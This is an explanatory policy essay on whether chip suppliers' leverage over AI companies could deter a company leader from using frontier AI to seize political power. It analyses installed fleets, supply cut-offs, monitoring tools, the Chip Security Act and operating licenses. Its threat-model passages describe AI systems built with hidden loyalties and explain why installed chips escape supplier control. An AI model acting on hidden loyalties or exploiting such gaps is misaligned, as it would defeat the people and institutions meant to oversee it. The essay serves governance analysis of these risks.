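# Why chip suppliers' leverage reaches future capacity but not installed hardware

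## The supply chain, the installed fleet and the deterrence argument

Companies that build the most capable AI systems run them on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Nvidia and a few other firms design these chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. No AI company can manufacture its own, so its suppliers have leverage over it. That leverage might serve as a political safeguard. If the head of an AI company tried to use its systems to take over a country, the suppliers could refuse to deal with the company, and a company head who expected this might never try.

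However, this leverage mainly affects future capacity. A cut-off, in which a supplier refuses to provide more chips, parts, software or service, stops a company from adding to its fleet. The company's installed fleet, meaning the accelerators already powered and connected in data centers, keeps working much as before. The safeguard's value therefore depends on whether a leader seizing control would need future chips or could manage with those already installed.

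### What accelerators do and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and building or running one means multiplying and adding those numbers an enormous number of times. An accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI. Developers link thousands of them in a data center.

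Training sets the numbers inside a model by passing data through it and adjusting them step by step. A large run occupies a great many chips for weeks. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100s to train Llama 3 405B, its biggest model of 2024. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test a method before staff commit to it. Inference means running a finished model, either for customers or for the company itself. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can change this split on any chips it controls, so a leader who no longer cared about customers could free up a good deal of capacity in the existing fleet.

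Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The rule, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations, in which the chip multiplies numbers 8 bits long, because AI companies now use them widely in both training and inference.

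H100e measures specifications on paper. Two chips with the same rating can differ in memory, data transfer speed and software stability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. For inference, it probably overstates the capacity of old hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. If recent chips are that much better at running agents than their ratings suggest, an ageing fleet is further behind them than the ratings suggest.

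### From design to data center

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each design their own accelerators. The work takes a year or longer and produces files that describe the chip's physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designers send these files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the processors on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the most expensive component, a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. TSMC and the memory makers in turn depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines.

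Finished chips go into servers, which then go to data centers that need to power and cool them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue; by the end of that year, the delay was down to weeks. Because of this delay, the number of chips sold is always higher than the number running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. At the time of a cut-off, some chips would be sold but not yet running, and a company could still install any that had already reached its data centers.

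The effect of a refusal to supply chips depends on which company refuses. Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, so Nvidia alone could do most developers serious harm. Anthropic is less exposed than most because it trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. A refusal by TSMC would affect all three kinds of chip. Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, is the only large designer it would not affect, because Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

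### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Many of the accelerators used to train AI models belong to hosts, which are cloud and data center companies that run accelerators and rent them to AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. All of them except Meta rent out part of it. Google has the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs.

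OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, was the exception among independent developers and owned most of its chips before SpaceX bought it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' accelerators with advertising and recommendation systems and, at Google, with cloud customers.

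Epoch AI estimated how much compute each developer used, rather than owned, in December 2025. The last column below shows each developer's share of compute, calculated by dividing its median estimate by the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Hosts | 11% |
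| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Hosts | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX | 4% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, OpenAI's share rises to about 15% and the others rise in proportion.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that these numbers vary a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e, which lends the estimate some support. The Anthropic estimate starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For DeepMind and Meta, the hard part is guessing how the parent company divides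 its fleet. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind gets a little under half and Meta's lab gets about half.

Epoch AI had published no later estimates for individual developers by the end of November 2026, but the fleets are certainly larger now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

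The same few companies also have several roles. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data center of around 300,000 H100e. Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors and has begun a program called Anthropic Direct, with $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, but outside partners will still secure the sites and power and manage the data centers. Hosting matters for leverage because a host can shut a tenant out of chips that are already running, while a firm that only sells chips ordinarily cannot. Google and Amazon are both chip suppliers and hosts.

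### The deterrence argument

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group led by the head of an AI company could seize control, meaning take political power illegitimately. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025, when they wrote. The chief executive could reserve the best of these systems for private use, or order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which armies and governments would later adopt. They roughly estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies at once, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. Running copies is inference, so the number available on a given day depends on the installed fleet.

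Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also point out that even dictators today rely on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse, and AI that replaces them removes that check. Chip suppliers look like one group whose cooperation the leader would still need. Extended to them, the reasoning becomes a deterrence argument, which in reconstruction runs as follows:

1. To seize control, the leader needs frontier AI.
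2. Frontier AI needs the continuing cooperation of chip suppliers. **(The installed fleet puts this premise in doubt.)**
3. Suppliers would refuse to cooperate with a leader who was trying to seize control.
4. The attempt would therefore destroy the means it depends on, and a leader who foresees this will not make it.

The premise that suppliers would refuse is debatable. They are spread over several countries, so a leader who had captured the American government would not automatically control TSMC or ASML. But they would have to notice the attempt in time, and Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect. Refusing could also be expensive. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner of 2026, with $42 billion in potential financing, and a supplier with that kind of stake in a customer would lose a lot of money by walking away. The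 objection from installed hardware holds even if every supplier finds out on the first day and refuses at once.

The problem, then, is the word "continuing". No company reaches the frontier without suppliers, and it is hard to see how one would stay there for years without them. In a passage that Forlini quotes, Anthropic told prospective investors that its ability to develop and deploy frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". That is good evidence that a company needs new chips to keep up with its competitors, but much weaker evidence that a company already at the frontier needs them this month.

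At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million is enough to run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time. If every chip supplier had cut OpenAI off at the start of 2026 while its hosts kept the machines on, it could have continued to run all its models and train new ones. But its computing capacity would have stopped growing, which would have been a serious loss. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

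Whether such a loss would defeat an attempt depends on what "frontier AI" means in the premise that a leader needs it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give reasons to read it either as a fixed level of ability or as a lead over others. Some of the dangers they describe come from AI that surpasses top human experts, and a company that has such AI keeps it for as long as its fleet runs. Other dangers come from a large lead over rivals and over the bodies meant to oversee the company. A cut-off erodes a lead, but only as fast as the rivals' own fleets and methods improve.

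## What suppliers can withhold: new chips and later generations

A supplier can withhold anything it has not yet delivered. For a fast-growing company, this includes most of the capacity it expects to have a year later. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the chips would already have arrived and the company could replace others from elsewhere.

### How suppliers ration scarce chips

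Accelerators have been scarce for years. In February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to assure investors that "we allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024). In an April 2026 interview, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, said that when he asks for more GPUs, Huang tells him they are already sold (Goldman, 2026). In a market like this, a company needs both money and an allocation, which is a promised share of a supplier's future output.

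Huang explained how Nvidia allocates chips in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang* in April 2026. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because both chips and data centers take a long time to build. The customer must then place a purchase order to get any chips. Nvidia fills orders in the sequence they arrive, but it may serve another customer first if the next one's data center is not ready. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to the prices it quotes.

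The process may not be so mechanical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, found this part of the interview disingenuous. Even by Huang's account, Nvidia decides whose data center counts as ready, so it could favor one customer over another. Huang also resigned in November 2026, according to Nvidia, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is interim chief executive. Nothing public obliges Kress or a permanent successor to keep a rule that Huang described in an interview.

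A customer that Nvidia cut off would mostly lose its place in the queue, and relatively little prepaid cash. Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to July 26 that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, and that some buyers with good credit have between 90 days and a year to pay. It took in $15.6 billion of customer advances in the first half of its fiscal year, twice as much as a year earlier, but held only $2.8 billion at the end of July because it had delivered most of the goods.

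When developers rent chips, the host usually holds the place in the queue. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs. The system brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the first racks went into operation at five hosts: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

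This makes it hard for Nvidia to refuse one tenant. If it told Microsoft not to give OpenAI any new chips, Microsoft could move other customers onto the new chips and give OpenAI the older ones those customers had used. To prevent this, Nvidia would need the hosts' cooperation or would have to cut them off too. Refusing the largest cloud companies would cost Nvidia more than half of its data center revenue. They accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion total in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

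Nvidia also buys from suppliers of its own. Its commitments to buy supplies, mostly memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract after nearly 30 years of business. If that is literally true, TSMC has considerable freedom to choose its customers.

### A cut-off in time order

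If a developer has 1 million H100e running and plans to have 4 million in a year, on the day of the cut-off it still lacks 3 million, or 75% of its planned capacity. A company that plans to multiply its capacity by *g* lacks 1 − 1/*g* of its planned capacity, so one that plans only to double lacks half.

An AI company can realistically plan to quadruple its computing capacity in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so about three-quarters of its capacity at the end of 2025 had not yet arrived when the year began. Outside forecasts of data center power imply that both OpenAI and Anthropic would grow about fourfold again in 2026.

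**Undelivered orders** stop first. This is easy for the supplier, which only has to keep the chips, and in a shortage it can ship them to the next customer in the queue.

If deployment lags sales by one quarter, Epoch AI's figures imply that about 4 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of the running stock. Some had not reached a data center. Nvidia often sells to manufacturers that build its chips into servers, and it may record the sale before a host takes delivery. To stop those chips, a supplier would need the server manufacturer's help.

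The company keeps any chips that have been delivered but not yet installed, and it can go on installing them, so its fleet keeps growing for a while after the cut-off. The table shows the size of this effect for the developer that planned to quadruple, assuming that it grows at a steady rate and that all the chips in the pipeline are already on its premises.

| Time from delivery to operation | Fleet after installing delivered chips | Share of planned year-end capacity lost |
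|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million H100e | 75% |
| One quarter | 1.4 million H100e | 65% |
| Two quarters | 2.0 million H100e | 50% |

A company that installs chips slowly thus loses less in a cut-off than one that installs them quickly, because it already holds more of its future capacity. CoreWeave's delay of only weeks puts it near the top row. The lower rows are also somewhat optimistic, because racks need networking equipment, power and cooling before they can work. A company that had received its GPUs but not its network switches might be unable to use the chips.

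Nvidia releases a new design every year. Huang told Patel that Vera Rubin Ultra would follow in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A developer that lost its supply in December 2026, with Vera Rubin racks already running, would at first have the same generation as everyone else. Its chips would fall behind in quality only when its rivals installed Vera Rubin Ultra.

OpenAI's growth gives a rough idea of how much newer chip designs add to capacity compared with running more hardware. In 2025, its data center power rose about 3.2-fold, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its capacity in H100e rose about 4.3-fold. The ratio suggests that better chips contributed a factor of about 1.3, and that most of the growth came from more hardware. The factor would probably be larger for running agents, where H100e understates the advantage of recent chips. Newer designs also matter more to a company that cannot get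 more electricity, since replacing old chips with more efficient ones is then its main way to grow.

### Why the seller's hold weakens after delivery

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes this shift in bargaining power between governments and foreign mining or oil companies. Before a company invests, the government has to offer good terms, because the company can take its money elsewhere. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or demand a larger share. Later writers call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original agreement becomes obsolete once the investment is made.

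A chip supplier is in the mining company's position. It can set conditions before delivery, including conditions on the customer's conduct, but it can't withhold chips the customer already has. Its situation differs from Vernon's case in two ways. The mining company still has to earn back its money after the bargain turns against it, whereas Nvidia's customers generally pay soon after delivery, so Nvidia has its money by the time it loses influence. Mines also last for decades, while a new accelerator comes out every year, and supplier and customer negotiate again over each generation. A customer that wants the next design has a reason to stay on good terms, so the supplier keeps its influence for as long as the customer wants to keep growing.

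The hold-up problem concerns the other side's exposure. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian considered investments worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it. In their example, a printer installs a press and rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, while the next most interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, and the printer will still accept. The $2,000 difference measures the printer's exposure.

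AI companies and their hosts become dependent on a supplier when they build data centers around a particular rack design and sign long leases before the chips arrive. A nearly finished building with no accelerators earns nothing, so its owner would make large concessions to get them. The supplier's leverage is therefore strongest just before delivery, when the customer has already spent heavily but has no chips to use, and it drops sharply once the racks are running.

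The same reasoning gives a way to measure a threatened cut-off:

threat's worth = present value of future supply from this supplier − present value of the best substitute

"Present value" means that later benefits count for less than earlier ones. The installed fleet appears in neither term because the company has it whether or not the supplier refuses. Suppose the developer in the example would lose 3 million H100e of expected deliveries and could find 1 million elsewhere. The threat is then equivalent to losing the use of 2 million H100e, discounted for the wait. Someone who expects to need computing only for the next few months would discount chips due in 2028 almost to zero, so the threat would matter very little to them.

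### What the company could get instead

AMD is the most direct alternative to Nvidia, because it also sells GPUs to anyone. Its chips make up about 20% of the capacity that Meta owns, according to Epoch AI, which does not know what Meta uses them for. OpenAI has also signed deals with AMD. Switching takes work, since most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Patel argued that this barrier is low for the largest developers, because they write their own low-level code and some of it already runs on other accelerators. Huang answered that Nvidia's engineers can often make a lab's software run twice as fast. He has an interest in saying so, but a developer forced to switch in a hurry would probably lose some performance at first.

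In-house chips work well as a substitute for a company that already has them. Google could lose Nvidia entirely and still have its TPUs, and Anthropic already runs on TPUs and Trainium. Huang dismissed Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend" and credited it with all the growth in both kinds of chip. That is hard to reconcile with the size of Google's TPU fleet, much of which serves Google itself. A company without a finished design couldn't complete one in time to help in a sudden cut-off. OpenAI is developing an accelerator called Titan, and Huang pointed out that companies have canceled many such projects. Buyers may also have to wait for chips with existing designs. Goldman reported that in April 2026 some of Amazon's custom chips were already largely sold out for years ahead.

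A company could also look for used chips, which Nvidia has less control over because it has already sold them. Determined buyers find ways around restrictions. A co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers, was under arrest in 2026 on charges of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of chips. But few owners wanted to part with their hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that customers were renewing leases on H100s at the same rates they agreed to two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028.

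Rented capacity would be the quickest replacement because the chips are already running, but very little was available in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges rentals, found every type of on-demand GPU sold out. Half the providers it asked had no room even for a cluster of 64 H100s or H200s, and customers had booked all capacity due to come online until August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At that price, a million H100s would cost about $21 billion a year. Large developers can afford that, as OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, but they would have difficulty finding a million chips that nobody else was using.

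The exception is a deal with another large owner, such as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so in principle there is plenty of capacity to bid for. A company under a cut-off would still need a willing owner, and an attempt to seize control would deter many of them.

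### Refusals further up the chain

TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs depend on the same manufacturer and memory makers as Nvidia's chips, which limits them as substitutes even if only Nvidia refuses to sell. Nvidia has reserved a large part of the coming memory and manufacturing capacity, and rivals cannot quickly add more. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips would use 60% of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Huang expects any shortage in the chain to clear within two or three years. Some of Patel's other guests are less optimistic, and even two or three years is a long time for a company that needs chips now.

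If TSMC itself refused, the company would lose every major source of new chips except Huawei, and it would have no manufacturer for chips of its own design. Its only other substitutes would be used chips and rented capacity. This would lower the second term in the formula and increase the value of the threat.

TSMC would also find it hard to cut off a single AI developer, because it makes chips for Nvidia and Broadcom and has no say over which data centers those chips end up in. It would have to persuade the chip designers to enforce a ban or stop producing for them altogether, which would hurt every other developer too. ASML, which sells lithography machines to TSMC, is even further removed from AI developers. If it stopped those sales, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, so ASML can also withhold only future equipment.

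### What refusing a large customer costs the supplier

During a shortage, a supplier loses few sales by turning a customer away, because others will take the chips. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 without counting on any sales of data center computing to China, which shows that it can keep growing without a very large market. If demand weakened, refusing a customer would cost much more. Three direct buyers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia would also still owe its own suppliers for components it had promised to buy.

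Nvidia's investments in its customers are harder to replace than its sales to them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that it spent more than $70 billion on shares of partners and customers in its last fiscal year. Patel put its reported investments at up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. It has also committed up to $105 billion in credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If Nvidia cut OpenAI off, its stake in OpenAI would lose value, and it might have to cover payments for the Ohio campus, which the cutoff would have left without chips.

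Cutting off one major developer would also give Nvidia's other customers a stronger reason to build their own chips or buy from AMD, even if they agreed with the decision. Huang told Patel that he wanted Nvidia to be dependable, so that customers could stake their whole business on a new generation arriving every year. Nvidia could justify a cut-off to them much more easily if the developer's conduct were flagrant and public than if Nvidia were acting on a suspicion.

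## Why deployed accelerators keep running after a cut-off

The chips a company is already using would keep working on the first day of a cut-off. A GPU in a data center needs electricity, cooling, a server to feed it data, firmware, and a driver. Firmware is low-level code that starts the chip and manages its power and temperature. The driver is a program on the server that lets other software send work to the GPU. Nvidia writes both, but the operator has its own copies, and in normal use neither has to contact Nvidia for the GPU to work.

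The one check the GPU runs that involves Nvidia is on its firmware, which loads only if it has a valid Nvidia digital signature. The GPU checks the signature with a key stored in its hardware, so the result is the same whether or not Nvidia still supplies the owner. Because new firmware also needs Nvidia's signature, the operator depends on Nvidia for new versions, and a cut-off would end those along with other support.

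Some of Nvidia's commercial software needs a license to keep working properly. For example, one product that divides a GPU among several virtual machines slows down if it can't get a license from a license server. This affects companies that give many office workers part of a GPU each, but developers that train large models use thousands of whole GPUs and can do without this product.

### Nvidia's denial that its chips have a kill switch

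A supplier could stop installed chips through a kill switch, a mechanism that lets an outside party disable a chip remotely without its operator's consent. Nvidia said in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs have none. At the time, some members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to report their location or to stop working without a license. A few days earlier, at the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. Nvidia's statement doesn't mention the summons, but the timing suggests that it was partly intended for Chinese customers.

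In the statement, Nvidia also argues that it should never build such a switch. Its main reason is security, because hackers could take over a control meant to let an authorized party turn off GPUs, and one flaw could bring down many systems. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and government access made users distrust it. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely, because the owner controls that feature. It compares a kill switch instead to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

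Nvidia has a commercial interest in this denial, and outsiders can't inspect the whole design of a modern chip. But the same interest makes it unlikely that Nvidia would secretly build a switch, because it could lose most of its foreign customers if the switch were discovered. A secret switch might stop an attempt to seize control, but it wouldn't deter one, because a leader who didn't know about it would have no reason to hold back.

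### Watching a chip and stopping it

Nvidia offers software called Fleet Intelligence that monitors installed GPUs. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a free and largely optional service. Fleet Intelligence gives customers an overview of their GPUs around the world, information about the GPUs' health, and a cryptographic check of their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

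On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites to check that the chips it shipped are still there. A new compliance chief will report to the board and to Huang, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The board reinstated Huang as chief executive in late November, 11 days after he resigned, ending Kress's time as interim chief.

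A monitoring program collects readings on the server and sends them out. To disable a GPU, an outside party would need a way to send commands in and a mechanism in the chip or its software that stopped work in response. None of the functions Martin lists stops a GPU on command, and Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can inspect the code. If a customer's reports stopped arriving, Nvidia would learn that something had changed, but the GPUs would keep running.

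The readings also show little about what a GPU is working on. If a company switched its chips from serving customers to planning a coup, their location would stay the same and their temperature might barely change. Fleet Intelligence could help show that a chip had gone to the wrong country, but it is poorly suited to giving suppliers early warning of a coup.

Nvidia's new requirement shows that a supplier can use its hold over future chips to learn about installed ones. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for GPUs. That motive lasts only while a customer expects more deliveries. The requirement also doesn't cover chips that US developers operate in the United States. When Nvidia announced the requirement, Fleet Intelligence was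 monitoring a little over 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions in service.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original version would have made companies such as Nvidia add location verification to AI chips before exporting them. The bill cleared its committee on March 26, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill.

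The text of that version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary 210 days to study possible methods and report to Congress. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips exported to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to tell whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo.

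Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, and so would regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. A third option is a location check by "ping", in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

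maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The calculation has no effect on whether the chip works.

The expected cost also suggests a system of paperwork and inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and $12 million through 2031.

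Huizenga's text would not apply any requirement to chips in the United States, so it would leave an American developer's domestic fleet untouched. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require anything that hinders a chip's operation, and it gives kill switches and geofencing, which limits where a chip will work, as examples. The text does not ban such features, but a draft of the bill prohibited those that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

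Two years after enactment, the Secretary would report on possible stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, and would then have up to two more years to require them. These measures might therefore arrive about four years after the Act passes, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the dates match Huizenga's text. Even the later measures would cover only chips going to, or moving within, foreign countries.

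The Act was close to passage in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so its exclusions could differ from those in Huizenga's version. But the Act's supporters still described it as a law about exports. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the aim was to tag "any chip that leaves the United States".

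### Licenses to operate a chip

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips during his career as a particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from booting up if they lacked a proper license under export controls. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the interview. He has not yet introduced the bill, so it is unclear whether chips inside the United States would also need licenses.

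Most of the public argument about feasibility concerns tracking. Foster said Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do what the Chip Security Act requires, although their trade association had called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, points to working prototypes of location checks on H100s. An operating license is harder to engineer because it has to work on a machine in someone else's possession, and an error would shut down a legitimate user.

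In outline, an operating license would be a digitally signed message that allows a particular chip to run until a certain date. After that date, the chip would stop or slow down unless it had received a new license. The issuer would not need to send a shutdown command, because it could simply stop renewing. If licenses last *T* days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, the fleet would shrink as follows:

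share still running after *t* days = 1 − *t*/*T*

With 90-day licenses, two-thirds of the fleet would still be running 30 days after the issuer stopped renewing them, and none of it after 90 days. An ordinary cut-off would leave almost the whole fleet running at both points.

Foster is concerned with smuggling, since a smuggled chip is worth little if it won't run. The same reasoning would fix the weak premise in the deterrence argument if it were applied to a seizure of control. A leader would know in advance that using installed chips would require someone's continuing cooperation.

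Chips now in service don't check for a license, so a license requirement for new chips would only gradually let the issuer cut off a developer's computing. Suppose that every new chip needed a license from some date, and that a developer quadrupled its fleet every year without retiring anything. The older chips would make up a quarter of its capacity after one year and a sixteenth after two, but there would still be just as many of them. A company that started with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would keep that much computing whatever the issuer did, which could be enough for a leader who needed a fixed level of AI ability more than a lead over rivals.

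Nvidia's security objection applies to licenses as well as to hidden switches. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key might be able to keep unauthorized chips running, and an attacker who disrupted renewals could shut down data centers around the world. An accidental outage that outlasted the licenses would do the same. Longer licenses make outages less dangerous but give a leader more time. Nvidia's warning that its GPUs are inside CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems is a weaker objection here, because a law could cover only data center chips, as the Chip Security Act does.

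Foreign customers might also refuse to depend on chips that Washington could turn off. China's summons over the H20 shows that suspicion alone can cause a seller trouble. If customers moved to Huawei or another supplier outside the system, the licenses would cover fewer of the world's chips, and American suppliers would lose some of their leverage.

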